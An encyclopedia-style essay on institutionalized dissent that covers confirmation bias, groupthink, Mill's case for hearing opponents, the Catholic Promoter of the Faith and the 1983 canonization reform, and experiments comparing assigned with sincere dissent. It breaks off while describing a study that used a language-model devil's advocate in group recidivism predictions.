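# Institutionalized dissent: devil's advocates, ethics committees and adversarial review

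## Why institutions appoint someone to object

Institutionalized dissent is the practice of assigning a person or group to find fault with a proposal before anyone acts on it. For centuries the Catholic Church employed an official to argue against candidates for sainthood. Courts in many countries hear a lawyer for each side. Committees at universities and hospitals review medical experiments before they begin, armies assign officers to criticize their own side's plans, and the US State Department lets staff send disagreement directly to senior officials. Most of these arrangements have an objector, who finds and states what is wrong, and a decider, who hears the objection and makes the decision, either of which can be a person or a body. The same pairing might also be used to check an AI system that revises its own values.

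Objectors take time and money, and they annoy the people whose proposals they delay. The case for appointing them starts from the claims that people reviewing their own conclusions tend to look for support, and that close-knit groups tend to silence doubt. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than the evidence for the second.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes or expects. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the experimental literature, contrasted it with the work of a lawyer, who builds a one-sided case on purpose. Someone with confirmation bias builds one while believing they are weighing the evidence fairly. This makes the bias hard to correct by telling people to be careful, since they think they already are.

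The standard illustration is a task the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. He showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them. They could propose other triplets, and he told them whether each one fitted. A typical participant guessed "successive even numbers" and then tried more successive even numbers, such as 8-10-12. If the true rule is "numbers increasing in size", the answer to every such test is yes, and the participant grows more confident in a wrong answer. Trying 3-5-7 would expose the mistake, because it fits the true rule but not the guess.

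Nickerson explained the error with a ratio. How far an observation bears on a hypothesis depends on its probability if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. When the ratio is close to 1, the observation is almost no evidence for or against the hypothesis. A yes to 8-10-12 is certain under both "successive even numbers" and "increasing numbers", so it cannot help anyone choose between them. People tend to consider only how probable the observation is if their hypothesis is true, even in a number puzzle where they have nothing at stake. Nickerson concluded from the evidence that once people have taken a position on an issue, defending it becomes their main purpose. But Norman Wetherick, an early critic of Wason's task, pointed out that you cannot tell from a triplet alone why a participant chose it, since someone might propose 3-5-7 to confirm one rule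 or to eliminate another.

Two further findings explain why a second person might help. In work that Nickerson reviewed, people could give reasons against their own view when an experimenter asked for them, but seldom did so unprompted. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016), participants wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems and then judged other people's arguments about the same problems. On one problem, the researchers presented a participant's own argument as if it were someone else's. Of the participants who did not notice, more than half (56% in one experiment, 58% in the other) rejected their own argument.

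About half the participants later reported noticing the switch, as Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* pointed out, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Those who noticed tended to have done well on the logic problems, so some of the effect may come from people who were not paying much attention. The result still fits the rest of the literature, which finds that people apply a stricter standard to a stranger's argument than to their own. That is a reason to have someone other than the author do the review.

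### Groupthink

Review by colleagues does little good if they keep their doubts to themselves. In his 1971 essay *Groupthink*, which he expanded into a book in 1972, the Yale psychologist Irving Janis described what happens when a close group's wish to agree overrides its realistic appraisal of the alternatives. His eight symptoms include an illusion of invulnerability, self-censorship, and self-appointed "mindguards" who shield the leader from unwelcome information.

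His best-known example is the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961 by exiles with American backing. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, opposed the plan in a memorandum to the president but said very little in the meetings. Kennedy knew of his misgivings but did not call on him when polling the group at the most important session. At a birthday party, the president's brother Robert took Schlesinger aside and told him not to push his objection further. Secretary of State Dean Rusk failed to pass on the strong objections of three officials outside the group. Kennedy had Schlesinger's objection in writing, but no procedure required the group to discuss it or the other doubts.

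Janis proposed nine remedies, including that leaders hold back their own preferences at the start, that separate groups work on the same question, and that members hold a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts before they commit. He also proposed that whenever a meeting weighs policy alternatives, at least one member play devil's advocate and challenge the majority's case as a good lawyer would. He offered these steps as hypotheses, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*, though managers and officials have often treated them as established practice.

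The evidence for Janis's full model of groupthink is mixed at best. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) already described it that way, and Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the historical case analyses and eleven laboratory studies and found little support for Janis's view that cohesion, the closeness of the group, was the central cause. In one of the experiments, members of loosely knit groups censored themselves more than members of close ones. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, is more critical, citing an experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of the model's predictions. Two held up, and seven relationships were significant in the opposite direction. With declassified papers and memoirs available, scholars now explain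 even the Bay of Pigs more by Kennedy's fear of political loss and less by the comfort of his circle.

The claims that survive are narrower but more useful for designing institutions. Esser found fairly consistent evidence that leadership matters. Groups with directive leaders used less of the available information and proposed fewer solutions, and groups whose leaders announced a favourite early tended to go along with it. He also found some support for the idea that poor decision procedures do harm. An institution can change its procedures more easily than it can change how close its members are. But the finding about leaders suggests that an appointed critic may achieve little if the person making the decision has already announced a preference.

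### Mill's argument for hearing opponents

John Stuart Mill made the philosophical case for hearing objections in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He observed that everyone admits to being fallible, but few people take precautions against it or consider that an opinion they feel certain of might be wrong. He argued that human judgment deserves trust only because people can correct their errors through experience and discussion, so they may rely on a judgment only while they keep the means of correcting it available.

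Mill argued that fallible people are entitled to act confidently on an opinion only if others are free to contradict it. He was answering the objection that if governments can levy taxes and fight wars on judgments that may be wrong, they can also suppress opinions they honestly think dangerous. He saw a great difference between presuming an opinion true because it has survived every opportunity to refute it and assuming it true in order to prevent refutation. He cited the canonization of saints, in which even the Catholic Church listened to a "devil's advocate" before it honoured the holiest of men.

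John Stuart Mill argued that an accepted opinion should be challenged even when it is true. In his view, people who never hear it challenged forget the reasons for it and eventually its meaning, and it becomes what he called a "dead dogma". He also argued that someone who cannot answer the other side has no ground for preferring their own.

Mill's condition for acting on a conclusion also applies to committees, though he was writing about law and public opinion. A committee with a deadline cannot keep every question open to everyone, but before it relies on a conclusion, it should give somebody a real chance to show that the conclusion is wrong.

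Mill thought people should hear opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them". Hearing them from their own teachers, in the teachers' words and with refutations attached, was not enough. When no opponents exist on an important question, he thought it indispensable to imagine them and to supply the strongest arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could invent.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

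Researchers still draw Mill's distinction between assigned and sincere dissent. Assigned dissent comes from someone whose role requires them to object, whatever they believe, and its usual form is devil's advocacy. Sincere dissent, also called authentic dissent, comes from someone who holds the opposing view.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that assigned dissent can replace sincere dissent. She told Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people expect the two to be equivalent because the information is the same. She thinks the information matters less than the jolt of meeting someone who really disagrees, and that nobody can argue properly with a person who is pretending. Psychologists have tested this claim experimentally. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management scholar at Yale, raised a related worry in *Yale Alumni Magazine* that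 colleagues typecast a lone appointed critic and discount the critic's objections as scripted.

Nemeth thinks a practice at the investment firm Finchwood Capital comes about as close to authentic dissent as a procedure can. After staff decide to buy a stock, they must spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, then defend the memo under questioning.

An institution that relies on sincere dissent may not get any. Everyone may agree, or the one person who disagrees may keep quiet, as Schlesinger did. Assigning someone to object guarantees that somebody speaks, and gives that person an excuse for being disagreeable. The role can also be used to make a sincere dissenter easier to dismiss, as happened to George Ball, a senior State Department official under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson.

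Ball opposed the Vietnam War out of conviction before his colleagues made dissent his official role. *Going to War in Vietnam* (American Diplomacy, 2007) recounts that in 1961 he warned Kennedy that the troop proposals under discussion would put three hundred thousand men in Vietnam within five years, and Kennedy told him he was crazy. James Thomson, who had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House, described what happened under Johnson in *How Could Vietnam Happen* (1968). By his account, colleagues encouraged Ball to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and invited him to speak his piece from time to time. Thomson called this process "the domestication of dissenters". The escalation continued, but Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, and the others could feel that they had given his side a full hearing.

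This is one insider's account, and Thomson was partly guessing at what the participants felt. He also conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet. But the episode suggests that sincerity is not enough, since Ball believed his objections and his colleagues were still able to treat them as a standing item on the agenda. This is called ritual review, which people carry out as prescribed but which does not change decisions.

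### The main forms

The oldest and simplest design is a single official who must argue the negative case, as the Promoter of the Faith did in Catholic canonization. Courts in the English tradition instead use an adversarial procedure, in which each party argues its own side before a neutral judge or jury. No one has to object to everything, because each lawyer has a client who wants the other side to lose.

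A research ethics board is a committee that must review research on human subjects before it starts. In the United States it is called an institutional review board, or IRB. Unlike a devil's advocate, it can refuse permission as well as object.

A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan, estimate or system as an opponent or sceptic would. Stephen Gerras, a retired colonel who taught at the US Army War College, wrote in Yale Alumni Magazine that the army typically draws such teams from experts outside the organization. A dissent channel is a formal way for staff who disagree, rather than people assigned to object, to write to senior officials, with a promise of a reply and no reprisal.

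### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Outsiders can usually find out what an institution's rules on dissent are and how people apply them, though they can rarely verify whether an objector is sincere. The histories of the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam suggest which rules to look at.

1. Who appoints, pays and promotes the objector? Thomson described officials who stayed silent on Vietnam in order to keep their "effectiveness", meaning their standing with the people above them, for some later fight. An objector whose next job depends on the decider has the same motive.

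2. Must the objector object, or only may? Schlesinger was free to speak, and afterwards reproached himself bitterly for his silence. A duty to object would have spared him the social cost of choosing to, though at the risk of the typecasting that Sonnenfeld describes.

3. What evidence can the objector see? As Vietnam became more sensitive, Thomson recalled, senior generalists shut out the specialists and considered some briefing papers too secret for them even to review. An objector who sees only what the proposer hands over can test the reasoning but has no way to check the facts.

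4. Must the decider answer before going ahead? Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright to put his misgivings about the Cuban invasion to the assembled policy-makers. According to Janis, when Fulbright finished, the president moved on to another agenda item without asking for reactions. A duty to answer, a rule that the decider must reply to an objection before the decision can go ahead, would have forbidden exactly that.

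5. Does anyone learn later whether the objection was right? By the end of 1966 the United States had more than three hundred thousand troops in Vietnam, as Ball had predicted. An institution that keeps no record of its objectors' forecasts cannot tell a critic like Ball from one who is merely contrary, and has no reason to listen harder the next time.

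## The Promoter of the Faith in Catholic canonization

A cause is the formal case for declaring a dead person a saint. The Catholic Church has long required evidence that many of the faithful regard the candidate as holy, so every cause has supporters before anyone examines it. A cause seldom has a natural opponent, but for about three and a half centuries the Church supplied one, an official called the Promoter of the Faith and popularly known as the devil's advocate.

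In 1171 Pope Alexander III complained to the king of Sweden that some of his subjects were venerating a man who had died drunk. Gray (2015) recounts in *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification*, a doctoral thesis in canon law, that the man was running a monastery while the abbot was away. After dinner he tried to stab two monks, who clubbed him to death, and some local people took him for a martyr. Alexander told the king that nobody could be publicly venerated as a saint without Rome's authority. In 1234 Gregory IX made this the law of the whole Church, leaving the decision to the pope alone.

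### From prosecutor to promoter

The promoter's job grew out of a problem in criminal procedure. Church courts followed Roman law in requiring an accuser, an accused and a judge, so they could not hold a trial if no accuser came forward. Few did, because an accuser who failed to prove the charge could suffer the penalty meant for the accused. Around 1200 Pope Innocent III allowed judges to open an inquiry themselves when someone's bad reputation was widespread. Critics objected that such a judge was also the accuser. From the late 13th century, bishops met this objection by appointing a separate official, the *promotor fiscalis*, to bring the charges.

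Canonists used much the same method to investigate saints, with sworn witnesses and prepared questions, and came to think of the candidate's holiness as on trial. Such a trial centred on what they called the *contradictorium*, in which two opposing parties argue before a neutral judge, as in many secular courts. A postulator represented the people who wanted the canonization, but for a long time no particular person had the job of arguing against it. Cardinals and the judges of the Roman Rota, a papal court, weighed the arguments on both sides themselves.

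Gray argues that a judge who has to think up both cases easily forms an early opinion and then discounts whatever conflicts with it. If other people supply the arguments, the judge only has to weigh them. Gray presents this tendency as common human experience, but it is also consistent with the experiments on confirmation bias that Nickerson reviewed.

The documents do not support the usual popular account that Pope Sixtus V created the office of devil's advocate in 1587. Sixtus founded the Congregation of Rites, the Vatican department that handled canonization causes, in January 1588, and his decree did not mention any promoter. Leo X had already used the title in a letter of 1519. During the 1590s the *promotor fiscalis* regularly took part in causes, and a record from 1595 describes him as the adversary of the parties. In 1630 Urban VIII ordered the promoter to put the difficulties of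 every cause in writing, and in January 1631 he appointed Antonio Cerri as the first permanent Promoter of the Faith.

Cerri's letter of appointment gave him unusually wide access to the evidence, whereas the specialists whom Thomson saw shut out of Vietnam policy had nothing comparable. Cerri could attend any meeting on any cause, including those before the pope, and object in writing or aloud on questions of law or fact. He could draft the questions for witnesses, read the candidate's writings, visit the grave and obtain an authentic copy of the whole record. He could also appoint deputies to do the same anywhere in the world.

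### Prospero Lambertini

The best-known promoter was Prospero Lambertini, an advocate at the papal court. Clement XI made him assistant promoter in 1708, and he held the senior post from 1712 to 1728. His appointment began to separate the office of promoter from that of *promotor fiscalis*. One man had usually held both, and the judges of the Rota had complained as early as 1567 that someone who punished criminals should not examine saints.

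Lambertini drew on his experience to write a treatise on beatification and canonization, which he published in 1734 as archbishop of Bologna and revised after he became Pope Benedict XIV in 1740. (Beatification, the step before canonization, permits veneration in a particular place or religious order.) In it he collected the theology and law of the subject and held that causes should follow the rules of a true trial. Pope John Paul II wrote in *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, the 1983 law that remade the procedure, that the Congregation of Rites had used the treatise as its rule for almost two centuries.

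As pope, Lambertini extended the idea to marriage cases. He had heard that church judges were granting annulments too easily, sometimes without a proper examination. When both spouses wanted the annulment, nobody in court had a reason to argue against it. In 1741 he created the defender of the bond, an official who had to take part in every annulment case and argue that the marriage was valid. His twenty years as an objector make this an informed endorsement of the role, though he had no measurements to back it.

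### A cause under the 1917 Code

The Code of Canon Law of 1917 collected the existing rules with little change. A cause went through two rounds of inquiry, one under the local bishop and one under Rome's authority, and a promoter took part in both.

Any Catholic could ask a bishop to open a cause, and the bishop could refuse. If he agreed, he appointed judges and a promoter at the same time, before they gathered any evidence. He then published a notice asking for the candidate's writings and for information. Catholics who knew of anything against the candidate had a duty to report it. People who had known the candidate wrote letters saying what they could tell, and the tribunal could not close its inquiry until the promoter had examined them.

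The postulator submitted a list of claims about the candidate's life and named witnesses who could support them. The promoter drew up the questions for the witnesses. The Code required these questions to be sober and purely historical, and forbade leading questions. The promoter also called his own witnesses, especially people who might have substantial objections to the cause. Pope Pius X had ordered in 1913 that tribunals hear opponents as well as supporters, and an inquiry that ignored his order was void.

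The tribunal sealed its records between sessions so that nobody could alter them, and witnesses swore to keep their testimony secret until it was published. When the judges needed experts, such as doctors to assess a cure, they had to appoint two, who worked separately unless the promoter agreed otherwise.

In the bishop's inquiry, the promoter's absence invalidated a session only if the tribunal had not summoned him. If it had summoned him and he stayed away, the session was valid, though he was entitled to examine the record afterwards. The Roman round was stricter. At least one of its two deputy promoters had to attend, even if the tribunal had summoned both properly. Writers sometimes overstate these rules by saying that any act without the promoter was void.

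The record of the first round went to the Congregation of Rites. There the Promoter General, appointed by the pope, wrote his objections, which canonists called animadversions. An advocate for the candidate replied in writing. The Congregation compiled the evidence, the advocate's case, the objections and the replies into a dossier, the *positio*. After studying it, the cardinals advised the pope on whether to let the cause continue.

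If he did, the Promoter General drafted new questions that reflected the objections already raised, and his deputies attended a second, more detailed inquiry into the candidate's virtues or martyrdom and any claimed miracles. When that record reached Rome, the promoter and the advocate argued in writing over whether the inquiry was valid. They argued again at three successive meetings on the merits, and again over the miracles. The evidence had to produce "moral certitude", which excluded reasonable doubt but not every possibility of error. The pope made the final decision and could decline to canonize even a well-proven candidate.

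This came close to a duty to answer, except that the advocate replied to the objections, while the cardinals and the pope read both sides. The promoter was also less independent than his powers suggest, because the decision-maker appointed him. In the local round, the bishop chose the promoter and could also preside over the tribunal.

### How hard the promoter had to object

The promoter had to take part in every cause, but he did not have to invent faults. In 1610 the *promotor fiscalis* in the cause of Charles Borromeo, an archbishop of Milan, stated he had nothing to say against the canonization.

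J. Noval, who wrote a commentary on the 1917 Code, thought promoters should raise even slight difficulties on the main questions, as predecessors described by Lambertini had done. He reasoned that an objection that looks minor at first often proves serious. He also thought a promoter could openly admit what the evidence had established. Gray translates this passage to mean that a promoter who does so gives his office too little attention. But the Latin that Gray prints in a footnote means that such a promoter fulfils his office very well ("optime satisfacit").

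On Gray's reading, the promoter should leave all the favourable points to the other side, as an opposing lawyer would. In the Latin, he was closer to a sceptical examiner, with a duty to look for problems and to be honest about what he found. The Latin reading partly answers Nemeth's complaint that nobody can argue properly with a person who is pretending, because a promoter who conceded the strong points gave the cardinals some reason to believe he meant his remaining objections.

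### Whether objections stopped anyone

These rules do not show that promoters kept unworthy people from becoming saints. In two early causes, doubts held a candidate back, but both predate the permanent office. In 1088 Pope Urban II told the Bishop of Nantes that he could not so easily canonize an abbot named Guorlesio. He wrote that nobody could become a saint without eyewitnesses to the miracles and the agreement of a full synod.

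The other was the cause of Peter of Luxemburg, a young cardinal who had died in 1387. A bishop recommended him to the Council of Basel in 1435. Some members had doubts, and the council thought the cause needed further investigation. When it discussed the cause in 1436, there was a call to hear from the "procurator of the faith" before concluding, although such causes did not yet have a regular official by that name.

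So a strict decider could turn back or delay a candidate without a standing objector, although there was a demand for one at Basel. To measure what the permanent office added, a historian would need to know how many causes stalled after the promoter's objections and how many would have stalled anyway. That count may still miss some of the effect, because postulators knew that a promoter would search their evidence for gaps, which gave them a reason to prepare better cases and perhaps to drop weak ones.

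People also couldn't check whether the promoter was right, because no later event could show whether a particular person was in heaven. By contrast, George Ball's forecast about troop numbers in Vietnam could be checked within a few years, and it came true.

### The 1983 reform

By the mid-20th century many people in the Church found the procedure cumbersome, and bishops were asking for a simpler one. Historians objected separately to the 1917 Code's heavy reliance on sworn testimony, since arguing over testimony is a poor way to study someone who died three hundred years ago. The Code gave documents limited weight, although it made some allowance for causes from the distant past. Pius XI set up a historical section in the Congregation of Rites in 1930, and in 1969 Paul VI reduced the two rounds of inquiry to one.

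John Paul went further in January 1983, with a law that put the bishops in charge of gathering evidence and gave the central job in Rome to a relator, an official who studies the cause and writes the dossier. The relator works with a collaborator from outside the department and follows "the rules of critical hagiography", which means applying historians' standards of evidence to the lives of saints. One author is now responsible for presenting the evidence both for and against the candidate, whereas the dossier under the old Code contained an argument between two people.

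Other people still check the relator's work. An undersecretary verifies that the bishop followed the rules. In older causes, and in some recent ones, historians vote on whether the dossier is sound. Theologians then vote on the merits, and a meeting of cardinals and bishops considers the result before the pope decides. Doctors examine claimed cures separately.

The promoter's work begins once the dossier exists, when he studies it with the theologians to examine any disputed theological questions before their formal meeting. He chairs that meeting, votes in it and writes the report. He then attends the meeting of cardinals and bishops as an expert, without a vote. In the local inquiry, an official called the promoter of justice has replaced him and performs many of his former duties. The law no longer explicitly requires either official to oppose the cause.

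Gray's test for whether the *contradictorium* survives in any new system is whether someone argues for the cause, someone argues against it, and an impartial judge decides. The 1983 law still has a postulator to promote the cause and a pope to judge it. But the Promoter of the Faith now chairs and votes with the theologians who evaluate the candidate, so his role has shifted from objector towards judge. Gray concludes that the reform substantially weakened the *contradictorium* and argues that applying the principle would still be useful.

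While writing the dossier, the relator has to consider the cases for and against the candidate. This resembles the arrangement Gray criticizes in the centuries before the promoter, when the people studying a cause had to conduct the debate in their own heads. The difference is that the relator does not make the decision, and several groups of experts review the dossier. But these experts start from a dossier that one person has organized, and none of them has the specific job of finding what it leaves out.

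Canonists disagree about what kind of procedure canonization is, and the answer partly determines whether a cause needs an opponent. In a 2006 book on the current law, L. Scordino treats canonization as judicial because, he argues, recognizing someone's holiness amounts to declaring a legal fact. On that view, a cause needs opposing parties for the same reason any trial does. Most commentators reject his premise, since no court can establish a fact about heaven. The case for an opponent would then depend on whether one improves the pope's judgment.

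### Did removing the devil's advocate produce more saints?

The number of saints rose sharply after the promoter stopped objecting, which people often cite as evidence of his importance. In *Martyrs and Confessors*, McCleary and Barro (2022) counted beatifications, mostly from 1588 onwards, and separated martyrs from confessors, who lived virtuously but did not die for the faith.

| Period | Confessors beatified per year | Martyrs beatified per year |
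|---|---|---|
| Up to 1977 | 0.7 | 5 |
| John Paul II | 12 | 40 |
| Benedict XVI | 12 | 97 |
| Francis | 10 | 165 |

The beatification rate for confessors rose about seventeenfold under John Paul II and has stayed near that level. The last three popes in the table beatified 485 confessors, 63% of the total since 1588. Beatification is the better measure of the change, because canonization comes later and the Church is still working through the backlog.

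The reforms changed more than the promoter's role. McCleary and Barro report that the reforms also cut the waiting period before a cause could begin from 50 years to 5, and the number of miracles required at each stage from two to one. They single out these two changes as making the increase easier. Either could have raised the numbers even if people objected just as much as before. Bishops had also gained more control over starting causes and had to complete only one round of inquiry.

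The pope also wanted more saints. McCleary and Barro see the reforms as part of the Church's response to competition from Pentecostal churches and, later, from secularization. In earlier work covering the popes from 1590 to 2013, they found that beatifications and canonizations of confessors rose with measures of competition from Protestantism and irreligion. Consistent with their account, Latin America, where evangelical churches had ended the Catholic Church's near-monopoly, supplied between 4% and 7% of beatified confessors before 1900 and 17% under Francis. The reform may still have contributed to the increase, since a pope who wanted more saints might have weakened the Promoter's role to get them.

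The figures for martyrs are another reason for caution. The annual rate roughly quadrupled between John Paul II and Francis, although the promoter had already lost his opposing role in 1983. Martyrs often come in large groups from a single war or persecution, so their numbers fluctuate. But the increase suggests that a pope's choices and the available candidates can change the totals greatly even when the rules on objection stay the same.

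The averages also divide the period at the wrong date, using John Paul II's election in 1978 instead of his change to the law in January 1983. Yearly counts from before and after the change would help, but they still could not separate the effect of changing the promoter's role from the effects of the other changes made at the same time. A better test would compare the share of causes that failed before and after the reform, and the reasons for each failure, because a count of successful candidates does not show whether the Church rejected fewer people or considered more of them.

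### Mother Teresa and Christopher Hitchens

Mother Teresa, the nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity in Calcutta, died in 1997. McCleary and Barro note that John Paul II waived three years of the five-year wait for her. In 2001 Church officials in Washington took testimony from the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had attacked her in his 1995 book *The Missionary Position*. He accused her of taking money from dictators and criminals and of giving sick people poor care. John Paul beatified her in 2003, and Francis canonized her in 2016.

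Hitchens was a witness in Mother Teresa's cause, though people sometimes describe him as its devil's advocate. Under the 1983 law, bishops must hear witnesses beyond those the postulator proposes, and these can include sincere critics. Hitchens offered the sincere dissent that Nemeth values, and he had no position in the Church to protect.

As a witness, Hitchens had no right to read the rest of the evidence, question other witnesses or see how anyone dealt with his objections. A hostile witness under the 1917 Code had no such rights either. But under that code, a promoter could have taken up Hitchens's testimony, looked for supporting evidence and used it in written objections that Mother Teresa's advocate would have had to answer before the cardinals. Under the 1983 law, the relator decides how much space in the dossier a critic's testimony deserves.

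## Experiments comparing assigned and sincere dissent

Psychologists can compare assigned and sincere dissent by giving the same problem to many groups, some with a role-playing critic and others with a sincere one. No such comparison is possible for Mother Teresa's cause, which happened only once, so nobody can know whether an official opponent would have achieved more than Christopher Hitchens did as a hostile witness. The experiments measure three outcomes that people often confuse. Some count the new ideas that members produce and rate their quality, some record whether a group looks for evidence on both sides of a question, and others use problems with known answers to check whether the group decides correctly. An objector may improve one of these outcomes without changing the others.

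### Criticism compared with consensus

Much of the early research came from scholars of business strategy who wanted to improve on the "expert approach". *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes this approach as basing strategic decisions on analyses and proposals from staff experts. The scholars tested two ways of adding conflict. In devil's advocacy, critics attack a plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, critics build a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate.

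In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with ordinary consensus in groups working on a business case. Groups using either form of conflict produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to keep working together. This is a drawback of both conflict methods for a committee whose members have to carry out the decision and keep meeting.

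In this experiment, half of each devil's advocacy group made a proposal, the other half criticized it, and the proposers revised it until both halves could accept it. The proposers therefore had something close to a duty to answer, so some of the benefit may have come from having to deal with the criticism as well as from hearing it.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, suggested that the results were better because arguing helps a group use abilities its members already have. Groups that used either conflict method wrote recommendations significantly better than the average of what their members could do alone, but consensus groups did not.

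Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of research on devil's advocacy found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, reported that past research had found both techniques better than expert-based approaches without conflict. Comparing these techniques with a plan that nobody criticizes is a weak test. The results give an institution a reason to prefer some criticism to none, but they do not show whether an appointed critic is as useful as a sincere one.

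Researchers have not settled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, the opposite of the 1986 result, but the groups using it took longer to finish their plans. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a management game. Dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positions and more satisfied participants than either devil's advocacy or consensus, which contradicts the earlier finding that conflict makes groups unhappy.

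Schweiger and Finger (1984) had already warned that the findings were equivocal. They saw signs that the order in which people received material affected the results, and questioned whether researchers had implemented the two methods properly in their experiments. Which method works better probably depends on the task and on how the experimenters ran it.

### Whether the objector means it

The business experiments did not include a sincere dissenter, but two experiments that Charlan Nemeth published in 2001 did. The first used a case about how much compensation to award. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant saw arguments that seemed to come from other group members, but the experimenters had programmed them all in advance. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. Another member,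 person B, either agreed or argued for a high award.

When person B dissented, the participant believed either that this was B's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases. After the deliberation, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these and separated the participants' own thoughts from paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments.

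Because the arguments were the same, any difference had to come from what participants believed about the person making them. The devil's advocate mainly led participants to think of more support for the position they already held, which psychologists call cognitive bolstering, and did little to prompt new lines of thought. This is worse than having no effect, because hearing the other side could make a group more confident in its original view.

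One possible explanation was that participants did not know what the devil's advocate really thought. To test this, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who participants knew held the view she was arguing, one who they knew did not, and one whose view they did not know. This time the researchers also measured the number and quality of the solutions that participants proposed. Participants did better with the sincere dissenter than with any of the three devil's advocates.

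The most troubling result for institutions involves the devil's advocate who was known to agree with her own arguments. She had the conviction that Mill wanted in an opponent, but the role seems to have weakened its effect. That fits Jeffrey Sonnenfeld's worry about critics who seem scripted, and George Ball's experience over Vietnam. An institution with a sincere critic may do better to give that person time on the agenda than the title of devil's advocate.

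Nemeth also thinks persistence matters. A role-player can stop when the exercise ends, but a real dissenter keeps arguing even when it hurts them, so the others may have to change their minds or find a better answer. That is plausible, but her first experiment didn't test it, because it held the arguments constant and gave the sincere dissenter no chance to be more persistent. The experiment does support the part of her explanation that concerns conviction.

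### Balanced search and losing investments

A group can generate many ideas and still favour information that supports the option it already prefers. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey measured this bias in 201 employees and managers from companies and public organizations, who worked in groups of three. In some groups, all three members had individually preferred the same option beforehand, while other groups had a majority and a minority. Half the groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy.

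Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. Confidence was an important part of the reason. People who discover that a colleague has reached a different conclusion become less certain and have more reason to check their own. A devil's advocate in a unanimous group presents opposing arguments, but everyone knows that all three members still agree.

This experiment is closer to office life than Nemeth's, but it isolates sincerity less well. People who prefer different options may also bring different facts or reasons to the discussion, so the benefit could come from that variety as well as from conviction. Sincere disagreement is also harder to arrange. A chair can appoint a devil's advocate at the start of a meeting, but to be sure of a real minority, the chair has to find out people's views before choosing the members.

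In 2009, Tobias Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey extended the comparison to escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more resources into a failing project after choosing it. They reported that sincere dissent restrained this tendency more than contrived dissent did. Escalation is a useful test because the group has already made a public choice and has a reason to defend it, like a ministry whose policy is going badly.

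The link to correct decisions is less direct. De Dreu and Weingart describe a 2002 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion. They also cite research by John Hollenbeck and colleagues on teams whose members each make a recommendation. Other things being equal, members whose recommendations are uncorrelated are more valuable as a unit than members who nearly always agree, because members who agree that often are redundant. A devil's advocate who has read the same papers as everyone else can question the reasoning but may have no new information to add.

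De Dreu and Weingart add that the benefit of disagreement breaks down quickly as conflict becomes more intense. *Minority dissent and team innovation* (2001) surveyed existing work teams and found that more dissent was associated with more innovation only where members took a large part in team decisions. The survey cannot prove that dissent caused the innovation, but its teams had a history and a future together, unlike most laboratory groups.

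Most of this research used small groups, short tasks and decisions with no consequences outside the laboratory. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989), which followed fast-rising middle managers over repeated sessions, is one of the partial exceptions. But a participant newly assigned the role of devil's advocate is a poor stand-in for a career objector such as Prospero Lambertini.

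The four experiments that directly compare sincere and assigned dissent come from only two circles of researchers, so independent replications would add a lot. None of the four required the group to answer the objection before deciding. The 1986 experiment required something similar but had no sincere dissenter. None of these experiments compared a sincere critic whom the group may ignore with an appointed critic whom it must satisfy, although institutions often have to choose between the two.

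### Language models as the objector

Several research teams have tried assigning a language model to object in human groups, because it has no career to risk and isn't deterred by unpopularity. Its dissent is purely assigned, so if people respond to an objector's conviction, as Nemeth thinks, they should find the model easy to dismiss.

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 120 groups (350 people) predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group also received a prediction from a separate AI tool, which the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. The tool was right on only about 56% of the pool of cases used in the study. In four versions of the experiment, a devil's advocate built on GPT-3.5 challenged either the tool's recommendation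 or the group's majority, and either asked questions at the start or took part throughout. A fifth set of groups had no devil's advocate.

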